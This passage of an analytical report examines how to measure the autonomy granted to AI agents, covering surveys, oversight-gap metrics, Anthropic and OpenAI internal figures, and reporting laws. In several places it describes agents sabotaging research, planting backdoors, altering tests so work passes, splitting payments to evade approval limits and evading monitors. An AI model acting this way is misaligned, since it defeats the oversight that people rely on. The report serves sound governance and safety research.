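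In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents claimed visibility but only 49% said they could audit every action, so at least 35% claimed visibility without saying they could audit every action. The gap is wider in Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), where 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said they gave agents the least access the task required. At least 61% were therefore confident without following the practice that would justify it. In each survey, the same people answered both questions, so differences between samples can't explain these gaps.

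Reported incident rates also vary. In Salt's survey, 49.8% had confirmed or suspected that an agent did something unintended, unexpected or unauthorised in the past year. In Cequence's, 65% said an agent had acted outside its scope, but more than half of those had caught a near-miss before it did damage. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, 95% reported at least one insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) notes that this figure doesn't show how many incidents were serious. The three figures together don't establish how often agents exceed their permissions.

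### Why these surveys are weak evidence of practice

The survey sponsors have an interest in alarming results. On 13 October 2026, Salt Security published its finding that only 17.5% of organisations could automatically stop an agent that misbehaved. Fifteen days later, it announced a product called Autonomous Defense (Salt Security, 2026). This interest doesn't make the 17.5% figure false, but Salt also chose the survey questions.

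Sample size is a smaller problem. The 12.5% figure represents about 48 of 380 respondents, and its margin of error would be about three percentage points if Salt had drawn the respondents at random. Estimates from a survey that recruits from the sponsor's own contacts or a paid panel can be off by much more, and surveying more people the same way wouldn't correct the error.

Respondents may also not know how much autonomy their company's AI has. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives said AI had high autonomy, compared with 14% of all respondents. SailPoint found that 71% of IT teams were informed about what data agents could access, but only 34% of executives were. ITPro also mentions a survey for Aembit in which 68% of organisations could not accurately tell agents' activity from people's, so their managers can only guess how often agents act alone.

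Automatic scans avoid some of this guesswork. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports that the security company Snyk scanned about 1.39 million code repositories from 3,044 business accounts and found evidence of agent components in 33% of the accounts. By comparison, 86% of Salt's respondents said their organisation used at least one agent. Both could be true, because an agent bought as an online service may not appear in a company's code. Snyk's data also covers only its own customers and doesn't show who approves their agents' actions.

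### What a better survey would ask

A better survey would ask about one agent over a recent period, and put the questions to someone who can look up the answers. Cequence came closer than most when it asked whether companies check an agent's authorisation at the moment it attempts an action (34% do). A survey designed to measure granted autonomy could go further:

1. Which of your agents took the most actions last week, and what can it change without approval?
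2. Of its last 100 actions that changed something, how many did a person approve beforehand, how many did someone review afterwards, and how many did nobody check?
3. Pick one of those actions at random. How long does it take to find the instruction that led to it?
4. When did someone last stop this agent, in a test or for real, and how long did it take?
5. Which of its permissions have changed in the past year, and who changed them?

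The second question would separate the cases that Vanson Bourne's categories combine, and the third replaces a claim about visibility with a small test. Asking only about the busiest agent would miss less active but dangerous ones, so the survey should repeat the questions for the agent that could do the most damage. Researchers could also ask both a manager and an engineer at each company, and survey the same companies every year instead of relying on people's memories.

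Companies would have to find their agents before they could answer a survey about them. Configuration files can help because they show that an agent is installed even when it isn't running. But the detector tested in *Detecting Shadow AI* reads only the files in a user's profile, so it misses servers that programmers have set up inside individual projects. Researchers should ask how each company compiled its list of agents and check some of the answers against exported settings and logs.

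## Measuring delegation inside AI companies

AI developers can measure how much their own staff delegate from the records agents leave on company systems, without relying on surveys or download counts. Their in-house use also matters more for loss of control than most customers' use does. A new model usually works inside the company that trained it before customers get access, and it helps build its successors there, so a mistake or sabotage can carry over into later models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the blogger astrangeattractor gives the examples of an AI system that sabotages alignment experiments or poisons the training of future systems. The risk to later models is a firmer reason to call AI research and development (R&D) a high-stakes context than the general worry that Stix and colleagues cited.

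In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that only direct evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. The public gets that evidence almost entirely through patchy, voluntary releases, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies could collect to track how much of AI R&D is done by models, and how that automation affects oversight and the pace of progress. Most of the team works at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

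They define oversight as understanding the R&D process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing the agents' output for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which depends on expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the oversight needed minus the oversight people actually carry out. It doesn't subtract capacity, because a company can leave capacity unused to save money or time.

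Suppose a team's agents produce 200 code changes a week, and each takes 15 minutes to review carefully. The demand for review is then 50 hours a week. The engineers could spare 60 hours but spend only 40, so the gap is 10 hours even though the team has enough capacity. If the agents double their output, demand rises to 100 hours, and the gap will be at least 40 hours because the engineers have only 60 to spare.

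The numbers are invented, and the 15 minutes would be hard to estimate because the review a change needs depends on what it could break, how reliable the agents are and how much risk people will accept in exchange for speed. Chan and colleagues expect people to disagree about that trade-off, so they study what raises or lowers the demand for oversight without specifying its absolute level. A company may be able to use their metrics to see that its oversight gap is growing, but not how large the gap is.

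More automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents that take over routine coding free researchers to check results, and they leave logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human employees. But agents produce more work to check, and their results may be harder to understand. Researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. If progress speeds up, each new model could also be a bigger jump in capability, so a wrong decision to train one could do more harm.

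### Five metrics closest to delegation

Five of the 14 metrics relate most directly to what work staff delegate to AI and how they check it. Chan and colleagues assigned the ratings in the table. Sensitivity is how much a company could lose by sharing the results.

| Metric | What the company collects | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | A short survey for each major decision | Low to moderate | High |
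| Researcher time allocation | Automatic records of how researchers spend their working time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects by level of oversight | Defects in samples of AI-generated work, and how people reviewed it | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Reports of agents undermining real R&D work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Permission lists | What agents may do, and with what approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

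The decision survey would cover choices such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. Staff would mark whether an AI system proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial the system was and describe any human oversight of it. A company could add these questions to the form staff already sign before a training run.

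Answers to a decision survey would be subjective, and researchers might play down the AI's part to protect their reputations. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that a broadly similar survey, which asked staff about their use of the model, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the coarse questions, their framing, and earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. A decision survey would also miss decisions that nobody recognises as decisions. For example, an agent that drops one of ten planned experiments because the first results looked weak has made a research decision that no sign-off form will record.

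Measuring how researchers spend their time relies less on people's judgment. Software would sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, directing an agent or reviewing an agent's output, and the company would publish average shares over time. A shift from writing to directing would be strong evidence of automation. Review time is harder to interpret, because it can fall when agents make fewer mistakes or when people stop looking. The company should at least divide it by the amount of work under review. If a team reviews for ten hours a week all year while its agents' output quadruples, each piece of work ends up with a quarter of the review time it got at the start, although the total hasn't changed. The software also can't measure how hard someone is concentrating, and employees may object to it on privacy grounds.

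The defect metric comes closest to measuring the oversight gap. The company draws random samples of code changes, data analyses and logs of how agents monitored a training run. For each item, it records what kind of human review it received, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects were found, when, and how serious they were. More frequent defects suggest a wider gap.

However, comparing defect rates across levels of review can mislead. Engineers probably read changes to training code closely and skim changes to scripts that draw charts. If 8% of the closely read changes turn out to have defects and only 2% of the skimmed ones do, that is because training code is harder to get right and closer reading finds more defects, not because review causes them. To learn what review achieves, a company could assign extra review at random to similar changes, then have a separate team audit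 all of them equally thoroughly. Even then, people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors.

A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine real R&D work, such as by sabotaging an experiment, putting a backdoor into production code or manipulating test results, whether or not it succeeds. For each incident, the company would record the model, the task, how much autonomy the agent had, how the attempt was detected, and whether it looked goal-directed or more like a misunderstood instruction. The compromise of OpenAI's research infrastructure by agents, which the company discovered in July 2026, would presumably count as an incident.

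Incident counts can rise because agents misbehave more, because there are more agents or because detection has improved. Another of the 14 metrics would help by measuring detection. In a red-teaming experiment, a model is instructed to subvert a copy of the company's workflow, and the company measures how often its monitoring catches the attempt. If monitoring catches 60% of these planted attempts and 12 real ones in a quarter, the best guess is that there were about 20 real attempts. That estimate assumes real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, which could be badly wrong for a system that is trying to hide.

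Permission lists are the easiest of the five to collect, since a company that uses agents must already have decided what they may do. Chan and colleagues also recommend the decision survey and time tracking as feasible starting points, although they rate the survey as no more feasible than the defect and subversion metrics.

### A permission list for a training team

A permission list gives the default level of approval for each action and notes any important exceptions. Here is an invented one for a team that trains models:

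| Action by an agent | Default | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs of training runs | No approval | None |
| Start an experiment on up to 64 chips | No approval | None |
| Start a larger run | Team lead approves first | None |
| Restart a crashed run | No approval, but an engineer reads a report within a day | None |
| Merge code into the shared training software | One engineer approves first | Changes to automated tests need no approval |
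| Change the training data | Two researchers approve first | One is enough at weekends |
| Change the monitoring software or its own permissions | Forbidden | None |

Some rows are risky in combination, though each looks reasonable alone. The limit of 64 chips applies to a single experiment, so an agent could start 50 of them and occupy 3,200 chips without asking anyone. The exception for automated tests is worse, because an engineer who approves a code change may rely on the tests having passed, and the agent can alter those tests without anyone seeing. The restart rule is safe only if an agent can't change a run's settings when restarting it. Otherwise the agent can modify a large run that it would have needed approval to start.

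The list also covers only policy, which may differ from practice. People may often grant exceptions without recording them, and approvers may barely look at what they approve. A company could fix part of this by adding figures from its logs: how often agents took each action last month, how often the listed approval was missing, and how long the approver spent. If agents merged 900 changes and the median approval took 15 seconds, the engineer's approval is probably a weak check, unless most changes were only a line or two.

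Lists are also hard to compare between companies with different infrastructure, and a detailed one could help an attacker. A broad statement, such as "agents cannot change training data without human approval", reveals less to attackers but is also less useful to an assessor, since it would leave out the weekend exception. Permissions alone don't show how much oversight a team needs, because a very reliable agent may need less review than a person doing the same job.

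### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI R&D its models perform, how it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates work from AL0 to AL5 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* lists over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt, based on a literature review and brainstorming.

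At AL0, AI is not used in the work. At AL3 ("collaborates"), it does large portions of a task while a person directs it closely. At AL4 ("leads"), it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it works with no human involvement, from identifying a problem to deploying a solution.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records, including Slack messages.

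A jump this large is unlikely to be rating error alone, but the exact figure is uncertain. Models may rate the work of similar models too generously. Agents also tend to document what they do, while a researcher's half-hour of thought may leave no record, so a method based on written records could overstate the agents' share. Having people rate a random sample of the same work would test for the first problem but not the second.

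The total number of projects behind the 26% may also have grown. Suppose people led 100 projects in February. If they still led 100 in August, and Claude led 35 more that nobody would otherwise have had time for, Claude's share would be 26% even though people had not handed over any projects they used to lead. The share would also be 26% if the total stayed at 100 and Claude took over 26 projects. People would lose more of their hands-on knowledge of the systems in the second case, but they would have more to supervise in the first.

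The AL4 label also covers very different kinds of supervision. Claude "leads" under human supervision whether a researcher checks every intermediate result or reads a summary at the end of the week. The index therefore measures the extent of automation but provides almost no information about the oversight gap.

Anthropic's oversight figures cover some of what the index omits. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the highest-priority cases.

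So nearly all of this oversight is itself automated. No staff could read a billion decisions, so automation isn't a fault in itself, but it makes the quality of the monitors critical. Like a high approval rate, a block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most bad actions. The 50 weekly cases are also ambiguous, since they may be all that deserve a person's attention or all that people have time to review. Detection rates from red-teaming, along with human review of some transcripts that neither system flagged, would help an assessor tell these explanations apart.

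### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

Eleven days before Anthropic's post, OpenAI published figures on its own research organisation, counting infrastructure and management staff as researchers. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than humans had worked.

At that ratio, agents run for a combined total of nearly 25 hours for each eight-hour day a person works. Someone who spends one of those eight hours supervising has about two and a half minutes to check each hour of agent time. The supervision burden depends on what the agents are doing, because an agent waiting for an experiment to finish adds to the total hours without producing anything to check.

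OpenAI also found that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a human an estimated four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

This is the most direct figure either company has given on how much agents depend on people during long research tasks, but it covers only successes, so it leaves out tasks on which people stepped in and the agent failed anyway. It also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and an AI classifier judged the rest. "At least one" intervention could be a single clarifying remark or a complete change of plan. A fall in the share would be as hard to interpret as the interruption rates for Claude Code.

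The two companies' headline figures are compatible, even though one suggests that AI is working more independently and the other that it still relies on people. A task that Claude carries out from a high-level prompt, with one correction along the way, could count as led by AI on Anthropic's index and as needing intervention in OpenAI's data. The figures can't be converted into each other, so they don't show which company delegates more.

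OpenAI states that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It also says that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce, but text volume is a poor guide to influence over decisions. If an agent writes 50,000 words of code and one sentence recommending which model to train, that sentence may matter more than the code even though it is a tiny share of the output.

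OpenAI also reports a change relevant to oversight capacity. Its researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and a team that used to hold office hours for troubleshooting experiments has stopped. OpenAI presents this as the removal of a bottleneck, which is plausible. The people who used to answer those questions may also be losing touch with how experiments go wrong, the loss of ground-level knowledge that Chan and colleagues warn about. OpenAI's post doesn't include defect rates or a permission list, which would help determine whether this is happening.

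OpenAI reported that in August it restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. An assessor who followed only Astra would have missed that the total amount of this training and experimentation hardly changed.

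### Why the share of AI-written code says little

Companies most often quote the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite 50% for new code at Google.

These percentages measure how much code AI writes, but oversight also depends on how that code is checked before it is used. Two teams could each merge 1,000 changes a month, 800 of them written by AI, and both would report 80% even if engineers on one team read every change and engineers on the other merged whatever passed the automated tests. The percentages also give a configuration file the same weight as the code that computes a model's reward if the two are the same length.

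The share of code that AI writes also isn't a good measure of research speed. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged production code, but the company did not yet believe that AI assistance had made its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later estimated, from about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speed-up due to AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). The two claims use different baselines, so both can be true. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

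Review speed is more informative than code share. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint inside Anthropic, which the company calls an example of Amdahl's law. The law gives the overall speed-up when one part of a process gets faster. If writing code takes a share *w* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

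$$\frac{1}{(1-w) + w/s}$$

If writing used to take 80% of the time and review 20%, making writing ten times as fast makes the whole process about 3.6 times as fast. Even instant writing would make it only five times as fast. To go faster than that, a company has to review faster, hand review to AI or review less.

Review is a bottleneck, which is mildly reassuring because it means people are actually reviewing the code. But the bottleneck also gives managers a strong reason to loosen review, and the share of AI-written code could stay at 80% while they did.

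### Signs that arrive late

CSET, whose report presents findings from an expert workshop, agrees with Chan and colleagues that benchmarks are not enough. It wants researchers and companies to collect existing indicators more systematically and to develop new ones, so that people can understand and forecast progress in automating AI R&D. Chan and colleagues track this progress too, but also whether oversight keeps up. If agents took over the monitoring of training runs, an indicator of progress would show the change, but researchers would need something like the defect metric to learn whether the agents miss problems that people used to catch.

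CSET also warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Chan and colleagues describe how their own metrics could miss one. AI might automate nearly all of the research while one human task, such as setting the overall direction, still limited the pace. Automating that task could speed up progress dramatically but barely move the metrics. They also acknowledge that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened.

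Permission lists may give earlier warning, because a company normally grants a permission before its agents use it. If a company's training team dropped its rule that two researchers must approve changes to training data, an up-to-date list would show this the same day. Any resulting defects might take months to appear, perhaps in the next model.

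## Who holds the data and how assessors could get it

An AI company that studies how its own staff use an agent can look up the agent's permissions, approvals and results in its own systems. When a customer deploys the company's model, several organisations each hold part of the record. An assessor who wants to know how much autonomy the customer grants has to ask more than one of them and match up the answers.

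### What each party can see

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Which model ran, and the text and tool calls in each request | Approvals and reviews in other systems, and whether an action took effect |
| Maker of the agent product | Settings, whole sessions, and approvals given inside the product | Reviews outside the product, and later consequences |
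| Deploying organisation | Its own rules, staff and results | How other organisations use the same agent, and sometimes which model it runs on |
| Cloud host | Computing power used, and any logs the customer stores there | What the work is for, unless the contract lets it look |
| Provider of a tool, such as a bank | Requests to its own service, and whether they went through | The agent's instructions, and perhaps that an agent is involved at all |
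| Outside researcher | Published tools, public code, surveys and whatever companies release | Nearly all private use |
| Regulator | Reports the law requires, and records it has the power to demand | Whatever nobody reports and it doesn't know to ask for |

According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a company that runs an agent as a service can access all of the agent's inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to store them, while a company whose tool the agent uses sees only the requests to that tool. Organisations that deploy agents can choose to collect a lot of data. Google Cloud, for instance, offers customers logs of events and errors, traces of the path an agent took, and the prompts and responses.

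One company can occupy several rows. Anthropic, for example, both develops Claude and makes Claude Code.

### Following one invoice

Suppose a hotel uses an agent made by an accounting-software company to pay its suppliers. The agent runs on a model that the software company rents from a developer. The hotel's finance manager lets the agent pay known suppliers up to £5,000 and has to approve anything larger. A laundry sends a bill for £6,200. The agent checks it against the contract and asks for approval, and the manager taps "approve" on her phone. The agent sends a payment request to the hotel's bank, which pays. Three weeks later, a bookkeeper finds that the hotel has paid the bill twice.

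The developer and the software company know which model did the work, but the bank doesn't. The hotel may not know either, because the software company can change models without the hotel noticing.

The permission is a setting in the accounting software, so the hotel and the software company both have a record of it. The developer learns about the £5,000 limit only if the software company includes it in the agent's instructions. The bank sees valid credentials for the hotel's account, and would see the same credentials with a £500 limit or no limit.

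The software company has a record of the manager's approval, with a name and a time. The model's developer may receive a line of text confirming the approval, or nothing if the software asks for it after the model has finished. Nobody has a record of whether the manager read the bill. The best clue is the number of seconds between the request and the approval, which is also in the software company's log.

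The bank knows that the money moved, but only the hotel knows the payment was a mistake, and only because its bookkeeper checked. The AI developer may never learn either fact. Anthropic, for example, cannot determine whether the financial trades Claude orders are executed.

An assessor would need to match the software company's approval records with the hotel's records of mistakes, payment by payment, to find out whether the hotel's approval rule prevents bad payments. The developer may have neither set of records, although developers have published most of the large-scale evidence on how people use agents. An outside researcher might discover that the accounting product includes a payment tool, but not that this hotel uses it. A regulator would probably hear about the case only if somebody complained.

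### Where the records break off

A developer's interface handles each request separately, which is why Anthropic could not reliably link its customers' requests into sessions. This can hide the behaviour an assessor most wants to find. Suppose the hotel gets a £9,000 bill and the agent has two helper agents pay £4,500 each, which is within the limit. Each payment looks authorised on its own, so an assessor would need to see the whole session to tell that the agent got around the approval rule.

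The missing link is often in the customer's data. Jellyfish Research used telemetry from companies running Claude Code, so it could group turns into sessions and compare them with GitHub activity. Claude Code and Google's agent toolkit can both produce records under OpenTelemetry, an open standard. A shared format makes it easier to combine records from different products, if the customers agree.

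Human review that happens after the agent acts is harder for an assessor to detect. If the hotel's accountant checks the agent's payments on paper every Friday, the agent still looks unsupervised to both the developer and the software company, so an assessor would have to ask the hotel.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues reported in 2024 that some cloud providers let business customers use language models without any logging of inputs or outputs, subject to automatic checks for abuse. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours, so they would be gone by the time a bookkeeper found a mistake three weeks later. Customers with highly confidential work have more reason to choose such terms, so the remaining data probably under-represent them.

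Providers can monitor use without storing records of it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues compare this with a messaging app that deletes harmful messages as they pass but keeps no record of the chat. A provider could likewise count payments and approvals as they happen and keep only the totals.

With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, there may be no company in the developer's position. The hotel could run one on its own server and report to nobody. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could notice very large deployments and ask the customer for proof that it identifies or logs its agents. They also suggest that tool providers, such as banks, could refuse agents that don't identify themselves.

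The first check would miss the hotel's server, which is too small and isn't in the cloud. The hotel's agent could avoid the second by using the bank's website the way a person does. Checks by cloud companies also have a serious drawback. A handful of companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting such requirements to high-risk tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and putting business use ahead of personal use.

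### Counting without reading

Privacy is the most obvious objection to collecting this data. The hotel's log names its suppliers and staff and shows its prices. As agents do more of what people used to do themselves, information about an agent becomes information about its user. It is often easier to get than other information about the user, because so much of it passes through a few companies. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that governments or those companies could use it for unjustified surveillance. Data protection law may also apply to the logs.

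Companies can reduce the problem by publishing only totals, as Anthropic did in its June study of Claude Code, which covered about 235,000 people. The sample had fewer than two sessions per person, so the data are better for comparing people than for tracking how one person's habits change.

The strictest version of this approach is differential privacy, which Chan, Ezell and colleagues mention as an option. The company adds random noise to each count before publishing it, so that nobody can tell whether a particular customer is included. In the standard method for a simple count,

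$$\text{published count} = \text{true count} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{standard deviation of the noise} = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon}$$

where a smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14. Suppose 40,000 customers let agents pay bills without approval. An error of 14 makes no difference to that figure. Now suppose three customers let agents open and close valves in chemical plants without approval. The published figure could easily be 17 or −11, and an assessor would learn nothing from it. Anthropic's exclusion of groups of actions with only a few customers has the same drawback.

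The best reply to the privacy objection is to give assessors more access when the stakes are higher. Chan, Ezell and colleagues distinguish how detailed the information is (totals, records without names, or identifiable records) from how much of it someone can get (everything, the results of approved searches, or particular records requested for a compelling reason). As a precedent, they cite the CFTC, the US commodity trading regulator, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

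A similar rule for agents could combine noisy public totals for ordinary use with confidential, named reports from the few deployers whose agents act without approval in places like chemical plants. Records of ordinary use, such as a hotel's laundry bills, would stay private. The rule wouldn't stop a government from abusing the named reports, which is a reason to keep the list of reporting deployers short.

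### Identifiers and logs

An agent identifier is a marker on an agent's output that shows the recipient an agent produced it. It could be a watermark on an image or an extra line in the header of a request to a bank. Some identifiers would show only that an agent was involved, while others would identify the particular agent.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues would let companies attach an "agent card", which could include test results for the underlying model, the agent's own tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for the agent. The hotel's card could give the £5,000 limit and a reference number for the manager's approval, and the bank could refuse a £6,200 payment that came without that number. If the agent also attached its identifier to every request it sent to the model, the developer could link those requests into a session.

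Identifiers are not fully reliable, because users can easily remove some watermarks and an agent could carry a forged identifier. Chan, Ezell and colleagues therefore expect that independent bodies may have to certify identifiers, as certificate authorities do for websites. If banks then accept only agents from certified companies, those companies gain power over everyone who needs a bank. The researchers point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free certificates, as an example of how to keep certification open. An agent card, like a permission list, would also record what an agent is allowed to do rather than what it does in practice.

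Activity logs cover more of what happens in practice because they record an agent's inputs and outputs. The main choice is how much detail to keep. More detailed logs are more useful in an investigation, but they cost more to store and analyse and intrude more on privacy. Logs may have to be kept long after an agent has finished, because harm may not appear until much later. Investigators may also need to combine the logs of several agents when one created the others or continued their work.

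*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that, even with automatic records, agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments should support standards for identifiers now and work with developers to analyse agents' behaviour in ways that outside researchers could use. Chan, Ezell and colleagues are more cautious, wanting more research on the costs before these measures become compulsory and suggesting voluntary standards as a way to learn.

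### Confidential reports and evaluators on site

AI companies have a different reason to withhold data on their own use of agents, since competitors could learn from it. Companies can also stop disclosing data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that after 2024, many frontier AI companies no longer disclosed how much computing power they used for pre-training. The paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. It suggests that companies could report AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, how they divide computing power between activities, and the share of research spending that goes on computing.

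Confidential reporting is a good reply to the trade-secrecy objection, but industry totals work badly when an industry has few companies. Suppose five companies report 40 subversion incidents between them, 31 of them at one company. The total would not show the public that one company was an outlier. If only two companies reported, each could work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. The regulator therefore needs the figure for each company, even if it publishes only the total.

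Permission lists are not among the candidates for government reporting, but a regulator could still ask general questions about permissions, such as whether agents may change training data without a person's approval.

A confidential report can still be inaccurate. Chan and colleagues worry that companies could understate how much they automate because they fear government intervention. They suggest that independent organisations corroborate the figures or collect them directly using a standard method. An auditor could, for example, choose 100 agent actions at random and trace each one from permission to approval to outcome. This is practical at a few AI companies but not at every hotel. Auditing the accounting software that hotels use would cover thousands of them at once, but would miss what their accountants do outside the software.

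In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). An embedded evaluator could notice things that an occasional auditor would miss, such as a training team that has got used to one approval when its rule requires two.

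To contribute much, such evaluators would need permission to choose which logs they open, speak to staff privately, and publish conclusions the company dislikes. Permission to publish such conclusions may be the hardest to secure, judging by Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment. Evaluators inside AI companies would be well placed to study how those companies use agents themselves, but not how their customers do.

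### What the law compels

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Deployers of these systems must assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they operate, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, under Article 26. "High-risk" covers certain products and listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that pays a hotel's laundry bills.

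The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Even then, deployers will have to keep their logs but won't have to publish them. The logs would help an authority investigate a known problem, but would not provide regular statistics on granted autonomy.

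The EU's Code of Practice applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and signing it is voluntary. Signatories commit to monitoring their models after release and reporting serious incidents. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

California's SB 53 places its duties on developers instead of deployers (MultiState, 2025). The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

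Such a developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk.

This duty is the most relevant one in the law for measuring delegation, but it is loose because the developer summarises whatever it assessed, and the statute doesn't mention permission lists, approval rates or defects. The public won't see the summaries. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements, and the final text exempts the summaries from public records requests. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets,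 but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 also uses "deploy" to mean only making a model available to a third party. A developer that uses a new model in-house for six months therefore does not have to publish a transparency report on it until it releases the model.

Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if a model uses it against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an agent acted outside its limits and wiped a company's records without injuring or deceiving anyone, the developer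 would probably not have to report it unless the damage exceeded $1 billion, the level the law treats as catastrophic. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual totals of the incidents it has reviewed. Because the reporting threshold is so high, these totals may be too small to show a trend.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Every three months, large developers must send a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that developers' frameworks must also cover models that circumvent oversight.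 The law firm Davis Polk considers the 72-hour deadline for incident reports a notable difference from California's law.

The final Act omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That removes the most direct way to check what developers report. The Act also does not regulate deployers as a separate class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which predates the final amendments. But the new office can adopt rules to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It might be able to use those rules to specify what a summary of internal-use risk should contain, and permission lists would be sensible to include.

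### When people work to the score

Once a measure has consequences, people have a reason to improve the measure without improving what it stands for. Suppose a regulator or an insurer asks what share of an agent's payments a person approves. A hotel that requires approval only for payments of £5,000 or more reports 30%, because most of its bills are smaller. It then changes the setting so that every payment needs approval, and the finance manager presses "approve all" at five o'clock each day. The hotel now reports 100%, but its large bills no longer get any individual attention.

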